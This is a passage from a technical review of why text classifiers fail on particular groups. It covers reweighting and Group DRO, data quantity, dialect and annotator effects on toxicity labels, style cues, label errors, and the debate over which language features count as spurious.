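Reweighting removes both errors in the formula. In the spurious-correlation data, the rare groups get a weight of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 and the common groups 0.625. Each group then counts as 250 comments, so the attribute term becomes one and the cue no longer helps predict the label. In the class-imbalance data, toxic comments get a weight of 5 and non-toxic comments about 0.56, which makes the class terms equal.

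Attribute imbalance leads to the same weights of 5 and 0.56, now for comments with and without a mention of religion, but the attribute term was already one, so reweighting has no distortion to remove. The problem is that the training data contain too few examples of how people insult each other over religion. If a slur occurs in 2% of toxic comments about religion and nowhere else, the chance that none of the 50 training examples contains it is 36%, and counting each example five times doesn't change that. With 250 different comments, the chance would be 0.6%. For the unseen attribute, the weight would be 0.25 divided by zero, which is undefined because there are no examples to reweight.

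The two kinds of error overlap somewhat. A dataset with 100 toxic comments also provides little evidence about rare insults, so reweighting corrects the class term but leaves the classifier with little evidence about toxicity. The spurious-correlation data also contain few exceptions. Still, the experimental results broadly match the arithmetic. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced only a network's final classifier, it helped against spurious correlation and class imbalance but not against the other two types.

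Reweighting can offset a cue in practice, but only under certain conditions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports that reweighted models too small to fit all their training data had worst-group errors of about 26% on the bird and celebrity photographs. Models trained without reweighting did about as well as random guessing on the worst group, or worse, at every size. Reweighting works less well on large networks. *Importance Tempering* (2022) summarises several studies in which it made little or no difference to deep networks trained to convergence. Group DRO had the same problem, because such networks have hardly any training loss left to reweight.

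The shortage of examples also limits Group DRO, because it learns from the same comments. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex models, whose loss has no separate local minima, some fixed set of group weights leads to the same solution as Group DRO. That equivalence can fail for neural networks, so Group DRO may find solutions that no fixed weights would.

Pre-training can make up for a group's small size because it draws on other data. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets. When an attribute was rare, pre-training on a large collection of photographs gave the most consistent gains. When an attribute was correlated with the label, the best method trained a second network to redraw each image with a different attribute value. Results varied a lot between datasets, and they concluded that nobody can choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone. I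 expect the same contrast between the two remedies in text, but their experiments don't establish that.

### When more data from a group helps

If the trouble is a lack of examples, the natural response is to collect more. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how the loss on a group falls as data grow:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

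$n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, and $n$ is the total. The first term in the sum is the loss that only more examples from the group can reduce. The second is the loss that more examples from any group can reduce, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains however much data there are. This fills the gap in Yang and colleagues' formula by accounting for groups that have a high loss just because $n_g$ is small, even when the data contain no spurious correlation.

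How much a group's loss depends on the number of its own examples, rather than the total number, differs by task. For photographs of animals and vehicles, Rolf and colleagues found that a group's loss depended almost entirely on the number of its own images. When they predicted the star ratings of history and fantasy books from readers' reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number in each genre. A toxicity classifier could fall anywhere between these two cases, because most insults are the same whatever the topic, but some are specific to religion.

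Under this model, rare groups should often be over-represented in training even if the only aim is good average performance, because the first few hundred examples from a group reduce error more than another few hundred from a group that already has many. If $\sigma_g$ is equal in every group, the best training share for a group with population share $\gamma_g$ is proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}$. With $p = 0.5$, close to the values for the photographs, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data.

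Rolf and colleagues also tested whether weighting could substitute for collecting more data. Weights that correct for an under-represented group give an unbiased estimate of the loss, but the estimate has high variance because a few examples account for much of the total. On the book reviews, weighting made the loss worse. Across their datasets, though, weighting and Group DRO helped most when one group was nearly absent from training. Reweighting can therefore help with attribute imbalance by making better use of the few examples available, but Rolf and colleagues found that a good mix of training data helped more.

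More data from a group can also fail to improve accuracy on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on training sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They used medical images, handwritten digits and the online comments used in CivilComments. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the training set contained only older patients or none. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in earlier training, nor poor accuracy on it, nor an imbalance of labels within it consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more data.

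Alloula and colleagues propose that it depends on whether the model represents the groups differently inside the network before fine-tuning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the representations of two groups with the same label, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two classifiers built on the same representation but trained with different group shares, they prove that

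$$|\text{Acc}'_g - \text{Acc}''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|.$$

If the groups look alike to the model and overall accuracy stays the same, changing their shares cannot change either group's accuracy by much. This bound is loose. For digits, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.17 between those above and below five, and about half that between red and green ones. The bound would therefore allow a change of about 17 points for colour, but accuracy hardly moved. The correlation between separation and sensitivity to group shares across the real datasets is better evidence. When Alloula and colleagues forced a model to separate the groups less, its sensitivity also fell, though from an already very low level.

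So the counts of invented comments aren't enough to predict how badly a classifier will do. If a pre-trained model represents toxic comments about religion much like other toxic comments, the row of zeros may do little harm to the classifier's accuracy. If it represents them differently, even 50 examples of each label may be far too few. Comparing the representations before collecting data takes little work if some labelled examples from each group are available.

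Pan and colleagues ask what mix of groups to aim for. With two labels and two attribute values, three numbers determine the share of every group. These are the share of one label and how common the attribute is within each label. The four types are different directions in which a dataset can depart from equal groups, and moving straight back to equal groups is not necessarily the quickest way to improve accuracy. On one synthetic set of bird photographs, oversampling to equal groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 36.6%, while oversampling towards the shares that their theory recommended raised it to 54.1%. They chose a starting mix for which the theory's recommendation differed strongly from balancing, so the size of this gain is not typical.

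### What the scheme assumes and leaves out

The formula assumes that core features and attributes can be cleanly separated. This assumption is open to objection, especially for language, because a mention of religion can be part of what makes a comment toxic. But even a perfect split causes a problem if the core features completely determine the label. Knowing the label then adds nothing to knowing the core features, so $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ equals $P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$, and the attribute term is one however strong the correlation. The formula would then imply that spurious correlations do no harm when the core features are enough to predict the label.

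Real classifiers rely on the cue even then. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which use the smallest possible weights that keep every training example at least a set distance from the decision boundary. Such a classifier must give the spurious feature substantial weight when fitting the whole training set with core features alone takes much larger weights than fitting only the exceptions. The spurious feature gets little weight when the two take about equally large weights. So part of the harm comes from how a model fits a finite dataset, which the three probability terms don't capture.

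Yang and colleagues also assume that attributes are independent of one another, both overall and given the label, which lets them replace the attribute term with a product of one term per attribute. Suppose that in the spurious-correlation data, the word "faith" appears in every comment that mentions religion and in no others. Each attribute has a term of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "toxic". With uninformative core features, the product gives "toxic" a probability of 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.5, or 128%. The assumption is risky for text, where topics, names and styles tend to occur together.

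Four is not the only possible number of types either. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use two. Diversity shift concerns features that occur only in training or only in use, and correlation shift concerns features that occur in both but go with different labels. For an attribute with a few values, their definitions become

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a \in S} |p(a) - q(a)|, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a \in T} \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)} \sum_y |p(y \mid a) - q(y \mid a)|,$$

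where $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ is the distribution in use, $S$ holds the values found in only one of them and $T$ those found in both. With equal groups in use, the spurious-correlation data have a correlation shift of 0.3 and no diversity shift, and the unseen-attribute data have a diversity shift of 0.25 and no correlation shift. Attribute imbalance scores zero on both. Class imbalance falls outside the definitions, which assume equal label shares. Here the four-type scheme is the more useful one, since it at least has a name for groups that are merely rare.

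Some causes fit none of the four types. Wiles and colleagues had to treat wrong labels and a small total dataset as separate conditions, because neither changes how common the groups are. Liu and colleagues distinguish a change in the shares of known groups from a change in the inputs that nobody can attribute to a particular group, such as a gradual drift in style. The four types cover only the first kind. The scheme also can't represent the changes that the mixture formula already excludes, such as new insults within an old group or a different labelling rule. Either of these can leave all four counts, and therefore both measures, the same.

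## Topic, dialect, author and annotator as causes of group shift

A list of cue words can pick out every MultiNLI pair that contains "never", but not the tweets in one dialect or the reviews by one person, because no single word marks them all. Classifiers fail on such groups too, because the groups may become more or less common, the texts inside a group may change, or people may label the same text differently. Reweighting can help when the groups' shares change, but handling new vocabulary requires new texts, and handling differences in labelling requires information that the text may not contain.

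### Topic and source

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained language models on Yelp reviews mixed with news and tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the test text a higher probability. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, meaning that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 32 equally likely words. When 90% of the training sentences came from news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

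Oren and colleagues used the same 500,000 review sentences each time and only added news, so a shortage of reviews can't explain the rise. Nor can a correlation between words and labels, because the task has no labels. Part of the rise would occur even if the model had learned the mixture perfectly. With 90% news, a perfect model of the mixture would give a typical review about a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of reviews would give it. Over a sentence of 15 words, this multiplies perplexity by $10^{1/15} \approx 1.17$, which raises it from 32 to about 37. The rest may come from training, because the number of steps was fixed and the model therefore saw reviews a tenth as often as it would have without news.

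Oren and colleagues reduced the damage without telling the model which sentences were reviews. They sorted the training sentences automatically into ten topics and trained for the worst mixture of topics within a limit:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_z p(z)\,\big(L_z(\theta) - H_z\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(z) \le \frac{p_{\text{train}}(z)}{\alpha}.$$

Here $L_z$ is the model's loss on topic $z$, and $H_z$ is an estimate of the loss that even a good model of that topic would have. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic that makes up 8% of the training data can receive at most 40% of the weight. News is harder to predict than reviews, so without subtracting $H_z$, training concentrated almost entirely on news. Bartelds and colleagues had the same problem with long Spanish recordings. The full method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points. A version that protected against any set of hard sentences, whatever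 their topic, raised perplexity above 80 because it gave so much weight to garbled sentences.

The method also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Hotel reviews discuss rooms and locations where restaurant reviews discuss food, so they are more than a new mixture of the training groups. The method's protection against changes in the groups' proportions therefore extended partly to new content.

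Classifiers may lose less accuracy when the topic changes. A classifier's input is the whole text, which usually reveals the topic, so the classifier can treat different topics differently. Koh and colleagues found only modest drops in accuracy for many of the shifts they studied between product categories and between time periods in Amazon reviews.

### Dialect

Speakers of different dialects can say the same thing in words that annotators judge differently. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, Alphabet's public toxicity detector. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and a phrase with the same meaning in African American English (AAE) a score of 95%.

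The training data for such detectors contain the same pattern. In 2018, Founta and colleagues published about 100,000 tweets, each with one of four labels. Zhou and colleagues used these tweets to compare training methods and inferred each tweet's dialect with an existing classifier. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Inferred dialect | Tweets | Abusive | Hateful | Spam | Normal |
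|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 63,880 | 17.7% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 65.4% |
| African American | 12,415 | 59.5% | 11.4% | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Hispanic | 10,395 | 64.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 25.4% |
| Other | 13,306 | 13.3% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 51.8% |

Classifiers trained on such data reproduce the association. Sap and colleagues trained one on these tweets and another on a smaller set of about 25,000. The second classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned tweets. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because most AAE tweets had the label "offensive" and the classifier usually predicted that label for them. Comparing accuracy by dialect alone would therefore suggest that the classifier worked better for AAE, so the groups must combine dialect with label to reveal its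 errors on inoffensive AAE tweets.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues helps estimate how much of the 42-point gap between 59.5% and 17.7% comes from the labels. They showed 1,351 tweets to separate sets of crowdworkers and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. The share fell to 33.1% when workers also saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. On a scale where "maybe" counts as half, the average fell by a fifth in both cases, from 0.55 to 0.44. If the share of AAE tweets labelled abusive also fell by a fifth, it would be about 48%, and the gap would shrink by about 12 points.

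This is only a rough guide, partly because being potentially offensive to someone is a different standard from being abusive. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Speakers of the dialect might have found even fewer of the tweets offensive.

The choice of tweets may explain some of what remains. The smaller dataset began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which can include words that members of a community use among themselves without offence, so the search returns an unrepresentative sample of AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but that assumption doesn't extend to tweets that researchers selected because they contain particular terms.

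The dialect classifier may also inflate the gap, since it too relies on words. A swear word could make a tweet more likely both to count as AAE and to be labeled "abusive". Sap and colleagues also tested their classifier on tweets whose writers had reported their own race. It rated tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people. When they divided another set of tweets by inferred dialect, the ratio was more than two. The ratio by race should be smaller anyway, because not all African Americans write in AAE. Still, inferred dialect had a correlation of only 0.21 with self-reported race, so Zhou and colleagues seem too confident in calling the inferred labels an accurate proxy.

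If the labels are biased, ordinary test results will hide part of the problem. The same kind of annotators labelled the training and test tweets, so when a classifier copies their mistakes, the test counts its predictions as correct. Group DRO can't correct this because it minimises the loss on the recorded labels.

### Reviewers and crowdworkers as groups

In the Amazon-WILDS benchmark, a classifier reads a product review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. Each group consists of one person's reviews. The training reviews come from 1,252 people and the main test reviews from 1,334 others, with at least 75 reviews per person (*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, 2021). Researchers report the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, meaning that the classifier is less accurate for about 10% of reviewers.

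Koh and colleagues found an average accuracy of 71.9%, but an accuracy of only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Chance accounts for some of the difference. Even if every review were equally hard, an accuracy measured on 75 reviews would have a standard error of about five points, and Koh and colleagues calculated that the tenth percentile would then be 65.4%. The remaining gap of almost 12 points reflects real differences between reviewers.

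The spread doesn't seem to be caused by the reviewers' absence from training, because it was similar for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. Neither giving rare star ratings more weight nor using group DRO helped. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces leaderboard results in which group DRO reached 53.3% at the tenth percentile, against 54.2% for ERM.

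Koh and colleagues suggest that some reviewers' texts may not reveal their rating. One person may write "does the job" and give five stars, while another writes the same and gives three. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a reviewer's other reviews, without their star ratings, would help a model predict that person's standards. With 20 such reviews as context, the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4% and the average from 72.2% to 73.4%. Both gains are small, and the standard deviation between runs was about a point. Either it is hard to infer from people's prose how generous they are with stars, or differences in generosity cause only a small part of the failures. Showing the model a few earlier reviews together with their ratings would be a better test.

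Crowdworkers also have individual habits, and in many datasets they wrote the texts. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. When Geva and colleagues gave BERT the identity of each text's writer, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

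They then kept some writers out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, they tested five sets of five unseen writers. Accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half of the tests.

A model might do worse on a new writer's questions because they are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size the same. If the questions were hard in themselves, a few more examples should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked familiarity with the writer. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the writers there differed mostly in how hard their examples were.

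A test on new writers can reveal a model's reliance on the habits of individual writers, but not on habits that writers share. It can therefore miss a cue as strong as MultiNLI's negation words, because an unseen worker probably used them in the same way as the others.

### When annotators apply different rules

Geva's workers changed what the texts contained. Other annotators only label texts that already exist, and may disagree about what counts as toxic or positive. Suppose that two pools of annotators see the same comment. In pool A, 30% of them call it toxic, and in pool B, 70% do. A classifier that sees only the comment answers "toxic" with some probability $q$. Its error rates in the two pools are

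$$e_A = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, \qquad e_B = 0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q.$$

The two rates add up to one for every value of $q$, so the higher rate is at least 50%, and it equals 50% only when the classifier guesses at random with equal probability.

Reweighting can't change this. If pool A has more than half of the weight, always answering "not toxic" gives the lowest weighted error, and it is wrong 30% of the time in pool A and 70% of the time in pool B. If pool B has more weight, always answering "toxic" is best, and the two error rates swap. At equal weights, every $q$ gives the same average error of 50%. More labels from either pool would only make the estimates of these error rates more precise. Group DRO can at best match the coin toss, which is wrong 50% of the time in each pool. In the invented data on religion and toxicity, by contrast, a toxic comment stayed toxic whatever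 the group proportions were.

A classifier that also knows the pool can answer "not toxic" for A and "toxic" for B, and its error is then 30% in both. The remaining error comes from disagreement inside each pool. Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $m$ be what the classifier knows about the annotator, $f(x)$ the best prediction from the text alone, and $f(x,m)$ the best prediction from both. Let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the gap in probability between the most likely label and the next most likely, given both. The difference between the lowest possible error rates is then at least

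$$R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{text},m} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(x,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne f(x,m)\}\big].$$

In the example with equal pools, the gap $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the two predictions differ for one pool, which is half of the cases, so the bound is 0.2. This equals the difference between 50% and 30%. When the best prediction is the same for every annotator, the bound is zero and knowing the annotator brings no gain. Zhu and colleagues think this explains why special training methods have often failed to beat ERM on image benchmarks, since the correct label for a photograph of a dog doesn't depend on who labels it.

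Zhu and colleagues also tested the idea on real disagreement, using sentiment labels that Díaz and colleagues had collected on a five-point scale from four or five annotators per sentence. One sentence said that old people's appearance contains much "lived life". Two annotators found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative, so no single label can match more than two of the five. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 59,235 sentences and tested it on 1,419 from blog posts about age. ERM and Group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy. When the model also received a profile of each annotator, including age and the region where they grew up, accuracy rose to 90.5%.

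A rise of 41 points is surprisingly large. For a demographic profile to predict nine labels in ten, people with the same profile would have to agree almost always, although annotators in general disagree a great deal. A detailed profile might identify a single person among the 1,481 annotators in the training data. The model could then be learning individuals' habits, which would help less in predicting the labels of annotators outside the training data. The results for ERM and Group DRO don't depend on whether this happened, and they are close to what one would calculate from the two pools.

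### Hidden common causes of text and label

The probability of a label given a text can also change while everyone's standards stay the same. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe how professional critics tend to write formally and give low ratings. Whether the author is a critic thus affects both the text and the label, but a dataset may not record this.

Suppose critics who write a certain formally worded review give a high rating 30% of the time, while other people who write the same review do so 70% of the time. If critics write 80% of such reviews, the chance of a high rating is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Later, ordinary customers start to write more formally, and critics write only 20% of these reviews. The chance rises to 62%, so the best prediction is now a high rating. Anyone who looked only at texts and ratings might wrongly think that people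 had become more generous.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, express this with a hidden variable $u$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid u, x)\,P(u \mid x).$$

The first factor, how critics and others rate a given text, stays the same, while the second, who writes such texts, changes. If the dataset recorded $u$, this would be ordinary group shift, and a developer could reweight the data to match the expected mix of authors. Without $u$, the developer can't tell which reviews to reweight.

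Yu and colleagues simulated such a change with Amazon and Yelp reviews. They inserted strings that named the source, and in the training data each source went with a particular sentiment 90% of the time. BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) was 91.4 when the test data had the same association, 64.8 when the association held half of the time, and 37.8 when it held 10% of the time. Their own method looks for features that stay similar before and after fine-tuning, and averages its predictions over low-level features taken from other texts. It scored 90.6, 70.1 and 49.2 in the same three tests.

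The method helps, but the model still did badly when the association reversed. The experiment also tests an easier problem than the one that motivates it, because a list of cue words would find the inserted strings, while nothing so obvious marks a critic's review.

### Style and concept cues

Zhou, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark for shortcuts that go beyond single words. They sort shortcuts into three classes: occurrence (the presence of certain words), style (a way of writing) and concept (a subject the text discusses). They test seven kinds of shortcut by adding them to existing datasets, so they know exactly how each one relates to the label.

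The simplest cue is the word "honestly", which was removed from a set of Yelp reviews and then inserted again in a share of them that rises in steps of 25 percentage points, from 0% of one-star reviews to 100% of five-star reviews. A second version draws from 15 phrases with similar meanings, such as "frankly speaking". A third adds a sentence naming the country or city where the review was written. The countries and cities in the test data don't appear in training, so a model can use this cue only if it recognises the category a name belongs to.

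For style, they had Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, rewrite texts in a formal or casual register, or like Shakespeare or Hemingway. For concepts, they used beer reviews, where the task is to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). One version adds a passage about aroma to reviews with high ratings and a passage about appearance to those with low ratings. In the other, every review gets a passage about aroma, and the aroma rating matches the palate rating.

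Each cue has one test set in which it goes with the same labels as in training and another in which the association is different (reversed, for all but the last cue). The table gives the F1 score in per cent, averaged over the labels. The first five rows are for short texts that express one of four emotional states, and the last two are for the beer reviews.

| Cue | BERT, same association | BERT, changed | Llama 3 8B, same association | Llama 3 8B, changed |
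|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 83.4 | 35.3 | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| One of 15 synonyms | 82.6 | 48.9 | 76.5 | 57.4 |
| Country or city | 84.5 | 41.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Formal or casual register | 80.5 | 31.3 | 73.5 | 42.1 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 64.2 | 19.2 | 56.9 | 20.2 |
| Aroma or appearance | 78.6 | 65.8 | 72.1 | 70.2 |
| Aroma rating | 90.5 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 44.1 |

Llama 3 8B was barely affected by the names of countries and cities but lost 31 points on register and 37 on literary style. An automatic search for suspicious words might find "honestly", but it would probably miss much of what makes a text formal. Larger models were not reliably more robust. On the Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 13B fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while Llama 2 7B fell only from 51.4 to 47.2.

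Methods designed for robustness protected against some cues but not others. A2R selects the sentences that justify a label, then predicts from those. On the Yelp reviews it lost less than half a point when the cue was a country or city, because it could leave out the one sentence that contained the name. It lost 36 points when the cue was literary style, because style runs through every sentence and selecting sentences can't remove it. AFR, which retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples from small groups, lost less than ordinary BERT in only 6 of the 12 tests.

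The style results probably reflect both the reversed association and flaws in the rewriting. In the literary versions, BERT scored only 64.2 when the cue agreed with the label, about 20 points lower than with inserted words. The rewriting seems to have removed some of the emotion from the texts. Zhou, Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that it may change the correct label of a middling review. These flaws affect both test sets, though, so they can't easily explain the 45-point drop when the association reversed.

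### Label errors in small groups

A low rate of labelling errors can make a large share of a small group's labels wrong. The MultiNLI training set has about 11,300 contradictions with a negation word and about 1,500 entailed pairs with one. If annotators mistakenly marked 2% of the contradictions as entailment, those 226 pairs would make up about 15% of the smaller group. The same error rate in the other direction would add about 30 wrong pairs to the larger group, or about 0.3% of its total. With similar errors in the test data, a model that labelled every pair correctly would score only about 85% on the smaller group.

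Remedies that give more weight to difficult examples also give more weight to mislabeled ones. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the training examples it got wrong. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, suspected that many of these examples had wrong labels. They removed outliers from the set that received more weight, defining these as examples whose internal representation in the model was far from the average for their label.

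They checked 100 outliers by hand in each of two datasets. In FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, 24 of the outliers had a wrong label, compared with 1 of 100 other examples. In MultiNLI, the numbers were 10 and 4. After they removed the outliers, accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group rose from 75.5% to 77.3%. Accuracy on the worst FEVER group stayed at about 50%, but that group has only about 60 test examples, too few to show a gain of a few points.

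The evidence that label errors hurt performance on the small groups is suggestive at best. Most of the outliers removed were unusual but correctly labeled examples. The MultiNLI group that improved, neutral pairs with a negation word, contained hardly any outliers. Chen and colleagues think outliers in other groups may have distorted the boundary between the labels.

### Telling the causes apart

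Low accuracy on a group doesn't reveal its cause, but a few tests can narrow it down, such as training a model on that group alone. Koh and colleagues did this with records of police stops in New York, training models to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy didn't improve on the groups where it had been lowest, and those groups made up more than 90% of the stops, so rarity could not have been the cause. Koh and colleagues suspected that the data for these groups were noisier. The same test would work for text if the group has enough examples.

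Most causes require some further record about the text or the people involved:

| Cause | What changes | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or source | Group weights, and often the content too | The source of each text, and tests that vary its share but keep its number of texts fixed |
| Dialect | Group weights, and possibly the labelling rule | New labels for the same texts from speakers of the dialect |
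| Reviewer | Content, and probably the labelling rule | Several rated texts per person, and other readers' guesses at the ratings |
| Crowdworker who writes the texts | Content within groups | Writer identities, and a test set from new writers |
| Annotator who labels existing texts | The labelling rule | Every annotator's label for each text, with some information about the annotator |
| Hidden common cause | Weights of groups that nobody recorded | A record of the suspected cause, such as the author's profession |
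| Style or concept | Group weights | Versions of a text that differ only in style or added subject, with the labels checked again |
| Label errors | Recorded labels, while the correct ones stay the same | A second, careful labelling of a random sample from each group |

A second round of labelling would help with several of these, as long as the dataset keeps each annotator's answers. In the two-pool example, if the pools are the same size, half of the combined votes on the comment are "toxic". A comment that every annotator finds borderline would get the same result, and only the separate votes would show that the pools disagree.

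## The case that language features cannot be sorted into spurious and genuine

Definitions of spurious correlation often assume that the attribute has no real bearing on the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, and Yang and colleagues' formula likewise separates core features from attributes. The word "not" is hard to classify this way, because it correlates with the label "contradiction" partly through crowdworkers' habits, but deleting it from a sentence usually reverses the meaning.

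Researchers rarely settle such cases with a formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, began their review of the literature by coding 65 papers and found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, no human would use it, or it was socially harmful. These criteria give mixed results for negation. It is relevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, and people use it to decide, but the rate at which it occurs with the "contradiction" label in MultiNLI may not hold in other datasets.

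### Treating every single word as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, avoid the sorting problem by counting every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature $x_i$ gives any information about which of the $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels is correct:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

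Gardner and colleagues reason that context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but the sentence might negate it or be sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate ratings should use the word. They intend their assumption for tests of whether a machine understands language.

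To find violations, they compare the share $\hat p$ of a word's $n$ occurrences that go with a label to the share $p_0$ expected if the word were uninformative:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is one third. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 1%, divided by the number of words to guard against chance findings, which puts the threshold at about $z = 5$. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore catches "nobody", which is nearly always in a contradiction, and also common words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment). A ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss many of these common words.

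Such leanings are hard to avoid. Suppose a task has two labels, and whenever a writer thinks of a negative example with the word "amazing", they discard it with probability $r$ and start again. Gardner and colleagues show that the positive share of examples with "amazing" is then $1/(2-r)$. If $r = 0.1$, the share is 52.6%, which the test would detect after about 9,000 occurrences. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

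In a large enough dataset, most common words could fail the test, so failing it is weak evidence of how much harm a word does. Gardner and colleagues looked for harm by giving trained models one-word inputs. For SNLI, the model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher with the 50 words most associated with that label than with the 50 least associated. For RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. The models had clearly learned the associations, but as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a one-word input may not show how a model treats the word in a full sentence.

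### Correlation with the label and effect on the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both words correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment of a sentence unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" may reverse it. He therefore distinguishes uninformativeness from invariance. A word is uninformative if its presence doesn't help predict the label. The label is invariant to a word if changing only that word never changes the label.

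He uses a small grammar to show that neither property implies the other. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective, and only the last two determine the sentiment. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the other two combinations with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$, or 80% when $\alpha = 0.6$, so "pizza" is informative even though the sentiment is invariant to it.

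The opposite case needs only the verb and the adjective. The shares in this table are invented.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Balanced data | More typical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizza is great | Positive | 25% | 45% |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | Positive | 25% | 5% |
| The pizza is disappointing | Negative | 25% | 40% |
| The pizza isn't great | Negative | 25% | 10% |

In the balanced data, every word appears equally often in positive and negative sentences, so no single word is informative. Yet changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the sentiment every time. In the more typical data, 82% of the sentences with "great" and 33% of those with "isn't" are positive. These correlations arise even when nobody writes carelessly, because people don't use the four combinations equally often. In a larger grammar, many more frequencies would have to match before every word became uninformative.

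Eisenstein concludes that researchers should concentrate on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though changing them would not change it. These correlations are also the least likely to hold across groups of reviewers, because the popularity of pizza varies between groups much more than the meaning of "amazing" does. Researchers need knowledge of the task to identify them, since counts of words and labels can't show what would happen to the label if a word changed.

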